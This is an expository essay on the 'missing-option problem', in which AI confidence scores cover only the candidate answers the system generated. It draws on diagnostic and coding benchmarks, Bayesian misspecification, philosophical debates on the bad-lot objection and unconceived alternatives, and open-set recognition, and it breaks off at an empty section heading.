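# The missing-option problem: when a model's confidence covers only the options it generated

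## How a model comes to be confident about a list of its own options

The missing-option problem occurs when an AI system lists possible answers, scores only those answers, and has left out the correct one. Suppose a diagnosis system reads a patient's notes and lists three diseases with probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, but the patient has a fourth. The 0.90 may be a fair judgement of how the three diseases compare, but the doctor can't tell from the output that the true disease is missing, because the three probabilities add up to one whether or not it is on the list. A coding agent that picks the best of its own patches runs the same risk.

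*DDx-TRACE* (2026), a benchmark of neuroradiology cases, puts models in almost exactly this position. At every turn, a model must give four different diagnoses with probabilities that sum to one, and it cannot assign any probability to "something else". A judging model labels each diagnosis as correct, an acceptable alternative or unmatched. The benchmark's confidence score is the total probability on correct and acceptable diagnoses minus the total on unmatched ones, so the unmatched share is (1 − score) / 2. The final score averaged −0.051 across 13 models, which puts about 53% of the probability on unmatched diagnoses. For Gemini 3 Flash, the best model on this measure, the share was 23%. These shares don't measure how often the correct diagnosis was missing, since a list can include it at a probability of 0.10, below three wrong ones.

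### Generator, scorer and softmax

A system of this kind has a generator, which proposes options, and a scorer, which ranks them or gives them probabilities. One language model often does both jobs. The candidate list is the set of options that reaches the scorer, and a missing option is a correct option that is not on that list.

Scores usually become probabilities through the softmax function. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, gives a standard version for multiple-choice questions, in which the score $s_i$ of an option is the log-probability that the model assigns to its text:

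$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{m=1}^{K} e^{s_m}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over the K listed options and nothing else. Say the three diseases have scores of −2.00, −4.42 and −5.81. Exponentiating gives raw probabilities of 0.135, 0.012 and 0.003, which total 0.150, and dividing each by that total gives 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. Now subtract 20 from every score. The raw probabilities become minute and the output is still 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so three good candidates and three hopeless ones can produce the same confident-looking result. (The 0.85 that went elsewhere in the first case is not the probability that the truth is missing. A language model also spreads probability over synonyms, spellings and other ways of starting the sentence.)

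There is still a good reason to normalise. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that, in five open models, normalised confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than raw confidence did, by 2.5% to 11.0% on classification tasks. But those tasks include yes-or-no questions and sorting news stories by topic, where the labels cover every possible answer. A list of options that the model generated itself may omit the right answer.

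### What calibration does and does not cover

A model is calibrated when the answers it gives with x% confidence are correct about x% of the time (*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, 2026). The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Current models tend to be overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found an average stated confidence of 88% in the favoured option, which was correct 79% of the time.

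Some systems do much better. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) tested a model named Jev on 172 specialty-training exam questions. Jev's calibration error was 0.030 in Spanish and 0.010 in English, and 98.5% of the answers it gave with at least 0.90 confidence were right. But the exam's options already included the right answer. The result therefore suggests that Jev's confidence is reliable when the list is complete, but doesn't show how often Jev would be right at 0.90 confidence if it had to write the list itself.

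Hiding a model's probabilities does not help much with the missing-option problem. *Aletheia* (2026), a clinical decision-support system with a calibration error of 0.275, shows doctors a ranking instead of probabilities. This is a sensible response to unreliable numbers, but the ranking still covers only the options the system listed.

### Coverage times confidence within the list

The coverage of a list is the probability, or the measured frequency, that it contains a correct option. (In research on when models should decline to answer, Phalod's paper included, "coverage" means the share of questions answered, which is a different quantity.) For a question with one right answer, an option on the list can be right only if the list contains the truth, and so

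$$P(\text{option is right}) = P(\text{list contains the truth}) \times P(\text{option is right} \mid \text{list contains the truth})$$

The confidence that softmax produces covers only the listed options, so it is at best an estimate of the last factor. If the diagnosis system's lists contain the true disease 60% of the time, its 0.90 for the top disease becomes 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54. Of 100 such patients, 54 have the disease at the top of the list, 6 have one lower down, and 40 have one that is not listed. The probabilities of the other two diseases fall to 0.048 and 0.012, and the remaining 0.40 belongs to the catch-all, the hypothesis that the truth is not on the list. Some methods add an entry for the catch-all. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) adds "none of the above".

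Multiplying the 0.90 by coverage works only if both numbers describe the same cases. Coverage may well be higher where a system reports 0.90 than where it spreads its probability across many options, so a benchmark-wide average can be the wrong number to use. The 0.90 also has to be calibrated on the lists that contain the correct answer.

A real system can reach about the same accuracy by listing the right answer more often but ranking it first less often when it is listed. In *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues (2026) analysed ten-item lists that GPT-4 wrote in 2023 for 392 published cases. The right diagnosis was on 86.7% of the lists and at the top of 54.6%. Dividing the latter by the former gives 0.63 for the second factor. GPT-4 was therefore about as accurate as the imaginary system,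 but accuracy alone doesn't show how their errors differ. Most of GPT-4's errors were ranking failures, which a better scorer could in principle fix, whereas no scorer could fix 40 of the imaginary system's 46 errors.

The same division is useful for studying people. In a study of oral pathology described in the review *Performance of Large Language Models Across Diagnostic Tasks*, ChatGPT-4 listed a correct diagnosis in 80.18% of its outputs and ranked it first in 61.80%; for specialists the figures were 86.64% and 82.28%. The specialists' lists were somewhat more complete, but their main advantage was in choosing from them. When the correct diagnosis was on the list, specialists ranked it first 95% of the time, against 77% for the model. Experts also miss relevant diagnoses. *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (1994) compared diagnostic programs with ten expert clinicians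 on 105 hard cases, and each program suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts found relevant but had not thought of.

Since the second factor cannot exceed one, accuracy cannot exceed coverage, however good the scorer is. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a case where accuracy reached this limit. The experimenters drew 32 answers per problem from a small model on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. At least one answer was right on 77.15% of problems, and selection with a perfect verifier scored 77.2%. Majority voting over the same answers scored 45.5%.

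A practical selector can also come close. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 nano write eight patches for each of the 500 software tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The eight included a working patch on 79.0% of tasks, and the selector, which had no access to the hidden tests, solved 76.4%. Of the tasks it failed, 89% had no working patch to select. A better selector could add at most 2.6 points.

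### How an option goes missing

Sometimes the generator cannot represent the option. A diagnostic program with a fixed vocabulary of diseases cannot list one outside it. Such strict limits are rare in language models, which can write almost any text. A language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) by comparing an internal vector with one vector per token. Because these vectors have far fewer dimensions than there are tokens, some tokens can be unable to get the highest score on any input. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, found such tokens in 13 of 150 public models and judged them too infrequent to affect quality much. Random sampling can still pick these tokens, with a small probability.

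Probably far more often, the generator could have produced the option but did not. An answer with a one-in-a-thousand chance on each draw will be missing from a thousand independent draws 37% of the time. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions from three small open models. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. They then added the true answer by hand and scored every candidate with a classifier they had trained on the model's internal activations. On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong one, even though the model had not generated it in 1,000 samples.

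When all of a model's proposals fail, it is hard to tell from the outputs whether the model could not have produced a successful one or just did not. Sunkaraneni and colleagues split the chance that $k$ proposals all fail into a floor, made up of cases where the generator has zero probability of success, and a remainder that shrinks towards zero as $k$ grows. Doubling their proposals from 8 to 16 raised coverage only from 79.0% to 79.2%. A floor would produce this plateau, but many cases with a very small chance of success would produce nearly the same one, so the paper treats the plateau as evidence of saturation and not as a measurement of the floor.

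A system can also find an option early and drop it before scoring. Search systems often have a fast retriever that passes a shortlist to a slower, more careful reranker. *OBLIQ-IR* (Abdalla, Abdallah and colleagues, 2026) studied searches for mathematics problems that share an abstract solution technique. The retriever placed 87% of the right documents in its top 1,000, but the reranker received only the top 100, which held 41%. *LUCid* (2026) proves that reranking cannot add relevant items, because the reranker's output is a subset of the retriever's. Beam search, in which a model extends several partial answers and keeps only the most promising, carries a similar risk. If the model gives poor beginnings a higher likelihood than the right one, pruning "can irreversibly discard the optimal trajectory" (*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, 2026). The obvious remedy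 for both systems is to cut later or keep more candidates, rather than to sample more.

### Errors that resemble a missing option

A user sees the same confident wrong answer whether the right option was missing from the list or the scorer ranked it too low, but the two failures need different repairs. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed 256 answers per problem from a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 500 competition mathematics problems. A right answer was among the samples on 88% of problems, but the most common answer was right on only 45%. On problems where a right answer was sampled but was not the most common, extra samples make the vote more lopsided in favour of the wrong answer.

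If an ambiguous question has two defensible answers and both are on the list, softmax may give each about 0.5. Confidence is then low because the right answers compete with each other, even though neither is missing. Coverage still makes sense for such questions as the chance that at least one right answer is listed, but the option probabilities don't, because they treat the answers as mutually exclusive. One prompt in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) avoids this problem by asking the model whether a single answer is true or false while showing it other candidates.

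"Hallucination" is the term most likely to cause confusion. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) took clinical questions, replaced the correct answer with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", and counted any other choice as a "hallucinated prediction". The experiment is good, but the label is misleading, because hallucination ordinarily means that a model has made something up, such as a reference or a lab result. In the opening case, the three diseases are all real and may all fit the notes. A model can also invent a lab result while discussing a list that contains the correct answer.

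### Comparative acceptance and independent checks

Whether a missing option does damage depends on why the system accepts its answer. Comparative acceptance means accepting an option because it beats the others listed. In the earlier example, three diseases had scores of −2.00, −4.42 and −5.81. If the patient's actual disease is added with a score of −0.50, it gets a confidence of 0.80, and confidence in the old favourite falls from 0.90 to 0.18, although the favourite's score is still −2.00.

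Philosophers know this weakness as the bad-lot objection to inference to the best explanation, the rule of believing the explanation that does better than its rivals. Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997), in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference*, point out that people can choose only among explanations they have come up with, so concluding that the best one is true requires a further premise, which in the terms used above is that coverage is high. *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* argues that the most influential replies fail to answer the objection, and that defenders should revise the rule. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, revises it to require justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations before anyone picks the best. That seems right for a scientist late in an inquiry, but it does little to help a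 system that has just written down four diagnoses and has no evidence about a fifth. Iranzo (2001), in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations*, argues instead that justification for believing an explanation does not depend on comparing it with rivals.

Some kinds of evidence do work as Iranzo describes. An option passes or fails an independent check regardless of the alternatives. For example, a proof checker goes through a proof line by line without comparing it to other proofs, so a valid proof stays valid even if many others were never considered. Passing a check supports only what the check tests. A valid proof need not be the shortest, and a patch that passes its tests need not be the best one. If the right option is missing from the list, a sound check can reject every option, which shows the user that they need to look further, whereas a comparison still produces a winner.

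Few domains have a sound way to check answers. Bay and Yearick's examples are code with a test suite, proofs with a proof assistant and numeric answers with a key, though they add that a wrong program can pass a test suite because the suite is only a finite proxy for correctness. Even small flaws in a verifier can greatly reduce accuracy. In the GSM8K experiment, flipping 10% of the perfect verifier's verdicts cut accuracy from 0.772 to 0.531, and a verifier that checked only an answer's format scored 0.213, about the same as picking at random.

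When the right option is missing, any acceptance is an error, and the chance of accepting at least one wrong option grows with the length of the list. If a checker wrongly accepts 5% of wrong candidates and its mistakes are independent, it will accept at least one of eight wrong candidates 34% of the time, and at least one of 32 wrong candidates 81% of the time. Running the checker again on the same candidates may not help much because, as *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) notes, a judge that wrongly accepts an answer once tends to accept it again, and other judges tend to accept it too.

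## What happens to rational belief when the true hypothesis is absent

A scorer can calculate correctly from good evidence and still become almost certain of a false option. Suppose someone wants to know a coin's bias, its probability of landing heads, and considers only two hypotheses, 0.3 and 0.5. The true bias is 0.8, and the coin lands heads in 80 of 100 tosses.

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of their likelihoods. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability that the data would have if the hypothesis were true. For a sequence of 80 heads and 20 tails, the ratio is

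$$\frac{P(\text{data}\mid 0.5)}{P(\text{data}\mid 0.3)} = \frac{0.5^{100}}{0.3^{80}\times 0.7^{20}} \approx e^{34.1}$$

or about 670 trillion to one. Anyone who began with even odds should now be practically certain that the coin is fair. But a fair coin lands heads 50 times in 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so 80 heads is six standard deviations from what the winning hypothesis predicts. A fair coin would produce 80 or more heads about once in 1.8 billion runs.

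The calculation is correct. The data are very improbable if the bias is 0.5 and far more improbable if it is 0.3, and the odds reflect only how these two probabilities compare. Comparing the 80 heads with the 50 expected at a bias of 0.5 is a test of fit. It needs no rival hypothesis, and a reviewer can use it on a suspect list.

### More evidence makes the error worse

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how badly a hypothesis $P$ predicts data that really come from a distribution $P_0$:

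$$D(P_0\,\|\,P)=\sum_x P_0(x)\,\log\frac{P_0(x)}{P(x)}$$

For the coin, the divergence from the truth is 0.193 per toss for a bias of 0.5 and 0.534 for a bias of 0.3. Each toss therefore adds 0.341, on average, to the log odds for 0.5, which gives the 34.1 after 100 tosses and would give about 341 after 1,000. Confidence in the false hypothesis keeps growing with more tosses.

This behaviour is general. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that, under certain conditions, belief ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses, which depends on the model, the prior (the probabilities held before the evidence) and the real source of the data. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proved that belief gathers around the available hypothesis with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence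 from the truth, even when the hypotheses form an infinite family of curves. The theorem assumes independent observations, enough prior probability near that hypothesis, and a limit on the family's complexity. For a short list of hypotheses like the coin's, the law of large numbers is enough to prove the result.

Berk also found that belief need not settle at all. This can happen when a fair coin is tossed and the only hypotheses are that the probability of heads is 0.3 or 0.7, which are equally far from the truth. If 55 of 100 tosses land heads, the odds are about 4,800 to one for 0.7, and if 45 do, the same odds favour 0.3. Both counts are ordinary for a fair coin. With more tosses, the favoured hypothesis keeps changing, and the odds in its favour typically grow.

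The closest wrong hypothesis can be good enough for some purposes. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a regression, which estimates how one quantity depends on another, can find the right curve even if the errors don't follow the bell curve it assumes. But "closest" here means closest in its predictions about the data. Two diseases can produce nearly the same test results and need different treatments, so a system that settles on the closest available diagnosis may still recommend the wrong treatment.

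### Giving the catch-all a number

The obvious repair is to put the catch-all on the list. Give it a prior of 0.01, which leaves 0.495 for each of the two biases, and suppose that under the catch-all every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Every count of heads from 0 to 100 then has the same probability, 1/101, while a fair coin gives exactly 80 heads a probability of 4.23 × 10⁻¹⁰. So

$$\frac{P(\text{catch-all}\mid 80\text{ heads})}{P(0.5\mid 80\text{ heads})}=\frac{0.01}{0.495}\times\frac{1/101}{4.23\times10^{-10}}\approx 470{,}000$$

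Assigning a prior of 1% to the possibility that the truth is something else changes the conclusion from near-certainty that the coin is fair to near-certainty that it isn't the right explanation. Even a prior of one in a million would have been enough, giving odds of 47 to one in favor of something else.

The catch-all's success depends much more on its assumption about biases than on its prior. Someone could just as well express ignorance by treating every sequence of 100 heads and tails as equally likely. Each sequence then has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the same as under a fair coin. No sequence of tosses can change the odds between the two hypotheses, so the fair coin stays ahead of this catch-all at 49.5 to one.

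The version that works is reasonably well justified for coins, because people know roughly what an unusual coin is like. They seldom have similar knowledge about open-ended questions. For example, the probability of a patient's fever, rash and liver results, given an illness nobody has thought of, depends entirely on which illness it is.

### Leaving the number blank

Some philosophers conclude that the catch-all should not be assigned a probability. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, trace the idea to Abner Shimony, who suggested in 1970 that a scientist should include a catch-all without giving it a prior. They also discuss John Earman's 1992 account, in which new theories are "shaven off" the catch-all and take their probability from it. Earman was dissatisfied with this account, partly because later theories would have to receive smaller and smaller shares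 of the probability.

Wenmackers and Romeijn develop the idea with a restaurant inspector. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of being infected with salmonella if the kitchen takes precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five dishes she tests are positive. The probability of this is 10⁻¹⁰ for a careful kitchen and 0.00032 for a careless one, so the evidence favours carelessness by more than three million to one. But the result is surprising even for a careless kitchen, which leads her to consider a possibility she had left out, that her test strips are contaminated.

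In their scheme, the catch-all has a prior $\tau$, and the priors of the listed hypotheses shrink by a factor of $1-\tau$. That factor is the coverage of the list before any evidence arrives. After evidence $E$, coverage becomes

$$P(\text{list contains the truth}\mid E)=\frac{(1-\tau)\,L}{(1-\tau)\,L+\tau x}$$

where $L$ is the average probability of $E$ under the listed hypotheses, weighted by their priors, and $x$ is its probability under the catch-all. If the inspector began with even odds, $L$ is 0.00016. Now set $\tau$ at 0.01. Coverage after the five positive tests is 99.9% if $x$ is 0.00001, 34% if $x$ is 1/32 (as it would be for strips that turn positive half the time) and under 2% if $x$ is 1. The evidence alone cannot tell her which of these to use.

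Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore keep $\tau$ and $x$ as symbols. Both cancel out of the ratio between the probabilities of two listed hypotheses, so she can still calculate that ratio. When she adds contaminated strips as a third hypothesis with an equal prior, it is 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. Ordinary Bayesian updating cannot add a hypothesis this way, because one that was not in the original set has a probability of zero, and multiplying zero by a likelihood leaves it at zero.

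They call this approach open-minded Bayesianism. In the version they prefer, the inspector mentions the catch-all only when a new hypothesis arrives, and otherwise treats her probabilities as conditional on the current list. They accept that these probabilities can guide her beliefs only on the supposition that the truth is on her list. The probabilities are therefore the same as confidence within the list. Making the condition explicit is honest, but it doesn't give someone who has to decide whether to close the restaurant a probability that the kitchen is unsafe.

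Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, doubt that the blank symbols make sense. If $\tau$ has a definite value that the inspector doesn't know, that value limits the prior a new hypothesis can receive. The inspector could give the contaminated-strips hypothesis the same prior as the other two only if $\tau$ exceeded one third. If $\tau$ has no value, it is unclear whether subtracting a new hypothesis's prior from it imposes any limit.

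Sterkenburg and de Heide also found a more serious problem, which is that a hypothesis written after seeing the data can fit the data perfectly. "The coin was bound to land in exactly this sequence" has a likelihood of 1, about e⁵⁰ times that of the true bias of 0.8. The next toss may refute it, but someone can then write another. They show that a stream of such overfitted hypotheses removes the open-minded Bayesian's guarantee of converging on the truth, even once the truth is on the list. They restore a version of the guarantee by limiting the priors of new hypotheses and counting only new observations as evidence for them. Under this rule, the inspector would need to do something like test a strip on clean water before she blamed the strips. The requirement seems sensible for systems that write their hypotheses after reading the evidence, as language models usually do.

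*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) is a recent example of this problem. Its Bayesian model estimates the probability that AI systems are conscious by averaging over a list of "stances", which are theories of consciousness and broader outlooks, weighted by their credibility. The paper acknowledges that the list is not exhaustive and that the resulting probabilities reflect only current theories. It mentions the option of reserving some credence for an "Unknown Theory X", though the model would then need a likelihood for the evidence under that theory. It also notes that broad stances can stand in for theories that nobody has proposed. For example, a person who expects the answer to lie in undiscovered biology can put weight on a stance that judges systems by their general resemblance to living things. A broad hypothesis covers more possibilities because it makes less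 specific claims, just as "some infection" covers more than any list of specific infections.

### Closed, complete and open problems

In *Bayesian Theory* (1994), the statisticians José Bernardo and Adrian Smith distinguish modelling problems by what the modeller can say about the truth. (The M in their terms stands for the set of models under comparison.)

A problem is M-closed if the true model is among the models being considered. Examples include a coin from a mint that makes only coins with biases of 0.3 and 0.5, and a well-made multiple-choice exam. In an M-complete problem, the modeller can write down a full account of their beliefs but compares simpler models instead, perhaps because the full account is too unwieldy to use. Someone who thinks every bias is equally likely but has to report either 0.3 or 0.5 is in this position, and can calculate how much accuracy each answer gives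 up. In an M-open problem, the modeller cannot write down a full account of their beliefs.

A coin with an unknown bias is therefore at worst M-complete for anyone willing to assume independent tosses, which is why the uniform catch-all worked. Diagnosing a puzzling patient or explaining a strange experimental result is usually M-open. Softmax returns the same kind of number in all these cases, so a user has to judge from the question, not the output, which kind of problem it is.

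### The bad-lot argument, premise by premise

Philosophers of science have argued about M-open problems for decades, mostly without the statistics. Bas van Fraassen raised the bad-lot objection to inference to the best explanation in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). Lipton (1993), in *Is the Best Good Enough?*, makes its premises explicit:

1. The ranking premise: testing shows scientists which of the theories they have generated is likeliest to be true, but not how likely that theory is.
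2. The no-privilege premise: scientists have no reason to think that their way of generating theories makes it likely that a true one is among them.
3. Therefore scientists never have good reason to believe that the best of their theories is true.

Lipton compares believing the best available theory to expecting a runner to win Olympic gold merely because she is the fastest miler in Britain. Under the no-privilege premise, coverage, the probability that the true hypothesis is among those formulated, is unknown. *Van Fraassen's Best of a Bad Lot Objection* (2021) uses a stronger premise, that the true hypothesis is always more likely to be among the unformulated ones. That would put coverage below one half in every inquiry, which is a lot to claim.

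Lipton rejects the conclusion and first challenges the ranking premise. Scientists can compare a theory with its own negation. One of the two must be true, so if scientists rank reliably, the winner is probably true and not just better than its rivals. *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* replies with the example of a burglary. Someone comes home to a broken lock, overturned furniture and missing valuables. "There was a break-in" explains all this, but "there was no break-in" explains none of it. If explanatory quality determines the ranking, any story that accounts for the evidence will beat its own negation, even if the story is implausible.

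The coin example suggests why this reply to Lipton is right. A theory's negation is the catch-all for a list with one entry, and its likelihood is undefined for the same reason as before. Lipton's comparison works when someone can find out what the evidence would look like if the theory were false, which is the purpose of a placebo group in a drug trial. Iranzo also rejects the ranking premise and holds that justification doesn't come from comparing rivals, but he needs some other way to judge a theory in each case.

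Lipton's better-known reply is that the two premises can't both be true. Scientists rank theories with the help of background theories, which tell them how their instruments work and what counts as plausible. If most of those background theories were badly wrong, the rankings would be unreliable. But today's background theories are the ones that scientists ranked highest in the past, and scientists could not have picked true theories unless they had generated some. Lipton imagines two isolated communities that were equally good at ranking in the past. One happened to think of true theories, and the other thought only of wildly false ones. The first would now rank new theories more reliably, even if both followed the same procedure.

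*Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* replies that "reliable ranking" has two meanings. The first is ranking theories by how well the available evidence supports them. Scientists may well do that, but they could do it even if their background theories were false, since evidence can mislead. The second is ranking theories by how close they are to the truth. That would require mostly true background theories, but scientists can't do it dependably. For example, geologists had evidence against continental drift until new oceanographic data shifted the evidence in its favor in the 1950s or 1960s, so they ranked theories properly by the earlier evidence when they put fixed continents first. The paper also questions whether background theories really came from inference to the best explanation, as Lipton's argument requires.

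Lipton's argument still has some force against the idea that science could be good at evaluating theories but permanently bad at inventing them. But he concedes that scientists do fail to generate an approximately correct answer in particular cases. The missing-option problem is about particular cases, so his argument leaves most of it unanswered.

In another defence recounted in the same paper, Jonah Schupbach accepts both premises but argues that no form of inference can guarantee the quality of the hypotheses people supply, so inference to the best explanation is not at fault when they are all false. The paper's counterexample is a person who hears scratching and the patter of little feet in the wall, and whose cheese disappears. The person considers an elaborate prank, a hallucination combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. The prank is the best of the three explanations,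 so the premises of the inference are true, yet its conclusion is very improbable. A good form of inference should at least make its conclusion probable when its premises are true.

### Unconceived alternatives

Van Fraassen's argument leaves open how often the truth is actually missing. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Kyle Stanford looks for an answer in the history of science. His target is eliminative inference, in which people rule out every option but one and accept the survivor. This works for a murder in a secluded manor with five suspects, an example from Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, because the list is closed. Stanford thinks that scientists often use it on questions about matter, heredity or the remote past, where the list is open. Magnus sets out his argument like this:

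1. Past scientists typically failed to conceive of alternatives to their favourite theories, which were successful at the time.
2. So present scientists also fail to conceive of alternatives to their favourite theories.
3. Therefore we should not believe our best present theories insofar as they result from eliminative inference.

*Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff, 2011) summarises Stanford's main cases, which come from nineteenth-century work on heredity. Darwin thought that parents' features directly caused their offspring's features, and did not consider that both might have a common cause in inherited material. Galton did not consider that the effect of one hereditary unit might depend on the others. Weismann did not conceive of a way for specialised cells to keep full copies of the hereditary information. Later biologists accepted these alternatives,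 which Stanford takes as evidence that they were serious possibilities and not sceptical fantasies.

Ruhmkorff objects to the sample behind the first premise. Stanford studied theories that have since been replaced, and a series of theories about one subject will contain at most one that current science accepts. If theories usually lose to unconceived rivals rather than to rivals scientists had already rejected, we should expect every case in such a sample to contain a missing alternative. The sample leaves out cases in which scientists had already thought of every plausible theory, and those could have counted against the premise. Nobody can yet identify those cases, so the bias is hard to remove. Because of it, Stanford's cases can't show how often scientists miss a plausible alternative.

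Magnus adds that an alternative that is later accepted may not have been a serious option earlier. All observations by 1785 were of objects too slow to show relativistic effects, so special relativity was compatible with them. But by the standards of the time it would have looked like an idle sceptical scenario, and physicists would have been justified in preferring classical mechanics.

Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith, whom Ruhmkorff discusses, object to Stanford's inference from past scientists to present ones. Stanford's evidence is mostly about individuals, and a scientific community, with more members and more time, may find what each individual misses. Other biologists filled the gaps left by Darwin, Galton and Weismann fairly quickly. Stanford replies that the space of serious alternatives seems to have no clear boundary, so we could not trust any finite search to exhaust it.

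Ruhmkorff replies that the history doesn't show this either. Scientists may be bad at noticing alternatives to their theories, but it doesn't follow that there is always an alternative they have missed. If each field has only a few plausible theories, every past failure removes one of them, and a long record of failures is a reason to think science is getting close to the true one. The same record supports pessimism only if there are many plausible theories left to try. Ruhmkorff doesn't claim to know which is the case. He grants that people who fully believe a theory because they have eliminated its rivals still need a reason to think no serious rival is missing.

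Magnus thinks the second premise can be defended without Stanford's cases. People can hold only a handful of possibilities in mind, and productive science depends on researchers sharing a framework they don't question all at once. Waiting until somebody had surveyed every alternative would stop research. On this account, missing alternatives are a normal by-product of doing science well.

Anjan Chakravartty resists this conclusion. He has called Stanford's argument a red herring because it adds nothing to an older one, the pessimistic induction: most successful theories of the past turned out to be false, so present ones probably will too. Defenders of science already need an answer to that argument, and the same answer should work against Stanford's. Chakravartty thinks a person should believe only the parts of a theory most likely to survive, such as its claims about the properties that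 cause the observed effects. Then "what you don't know can't hurt you", as Spelda and Stritecky quote him in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Do for Scientific Realism?*, because an unconceived theory might replace much of the old one and leave those beliefs intact.

Stanford responds to selective views that people can only identify in hindsight which parts of a theory survive. Magnus answers the charge that the newer argument is redundant by finding a reply that works against the older argument but not against the newer one. Lipton once compared science to natural selection, in which the failure of weak theories is a reason to expect the survivors to be fit. But selection can only pick from theories that somebody has imagined. Similarly, in an AI system, a better scorer doesn't make up for a generator that keeps missing the same option.

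Magnus nevertheless limits the conclusion to particular cases. Stanford would extend his doubts to the claim that gravity bends the light of distant stars. Magnus points out that eclipse observations confirm the effect for the sun, which is a typical star, so nobody had to reach the claim by eliminating rival hypotheses. This limited version seems the most useful form of Stanford's argument, because it focuses on how people reached a belief and whether they had good reason to think their list of hypotheses was complete.

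### Which premises apply to a model

Lipton's ranking premise applies to many AI systems by design. Whether scientists can judge theories only by comparison is disputed, but softmax confidence is always comparative. Some software explicitly carries out inference to the best explanation. *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models* (2024) describes IBE-Eval, which has a language model write an explanation for each option in a multiple-choice question, scores each explanation on several criteria and selects the one with the highest combined score. The bad-lot objection does not apply to a multiple-choice question whose options include the right answer, but it would apply in full if the model had written the options itself.

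The no-privilege premise is weaker for models than for scientists, because people can run a model on hundreds of cases with known answers and measure its coverage, as later studies of scientific and diagnostic AI do. Nobody can rerun nineteenth-century biology this way. But benchmarks have the opposite bias to the one Ruhmkorff found in Stanford's sample. In Stanford's cases the right answer was missing, whereas a benchmark contains only questions whose right answer someone has already thought of, so coverage could be much lower on open questions.

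Lipton's argument from background knowledge also applies differently to a language model, because the model takes most of its background from human writing. Its success at ranking hypotheses is evidence that human authors generated many true ones, but weaker evidence that the model will generate true ones itself. Being able to recognise a true answer does not guarantee being able to generate it. In an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, a classifier using a model's activations identified some true answers that the model never produced.

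Stanford's historical premise does not apply directly to language models, since Darwin's oversights are no evidence of what a model will overlook. But if Magnus is right that shared frameworks keep scientists from seeing alternatives, a model trained on those scientists' papers could miss the same alternatives.

Spelda and Stritecky, who compare the two cases directly, are more hopeful. They suggest that scientists miss some alternatives because the scientific method reflects human cognitive habits. A machine-learning system with different habits could learn from the available evidence and then generate possible phenomena in areas that human theories leave out. Scientists would combine the results with their own understanding, and a theory that held up would deserve more confidence than before. The proposal depends on choosing a suitable model and controlling how far the evidence constrains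 what it generates. Spelda and Stritecky also criticize older automated-discovery programs for expressing knowledge in formalisms that humans had already established. Language models trained on human prose seem open to a similar criticism, so the case for non-human habits is probably stronger for systems that learn from raw measurements.

Forber and Godfrey-Smith's point about communities carries over only if the members miss different hypotheses. The plateau in Sunkaraneni and colleagues' coding experiment suggests that repeated samples from one model are a poor substitute for a community. A person working with a model may do better. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) recommends that language models suggest hypotheses a person might not have considered, and that people do the justifying. It cites a study in which GPT-based assistants proposed accounts of how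 a crime might have happened, and investigators found some of them new and worth exploring, even if they were ultimately wrong. Adding such suggestions to a person's list cannot lower its coverage. But a suggestion can be new to the investigators without making the list any more likely to include the true account, so novelty doesn't measure how much coverage has improved.

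## Open-set recognition: classifiers that may answer "unknown"

Computer-vision researchers have long worked on a version of the missing-option problem in which the candidate list never changes. An ordinary image classifier learns a fixed set of classes and scores every later image against only those classes, so if an image shows some other kind of object, the right option is missing.

Softmax turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities, so a network that has learned only cats and dogs has to divide its probability between "cat" and "dog" when the picture shows an airplane. An even split would at least warn the user, but the network has learned only the features that separate cats from dogs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that an airplane that happens to have some of those features can get a confident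 label. Boult, Cruz and colleagues (2019) write that "uncertain is not unknown" in *Learning and the Unknown*.

Open-set recognition is the task of naming objects from the known classes and answering "unknown" for everything else. Assigning a probability to this catch-all answer is as hard as it is in the Bayesian version.

### Open-space risk

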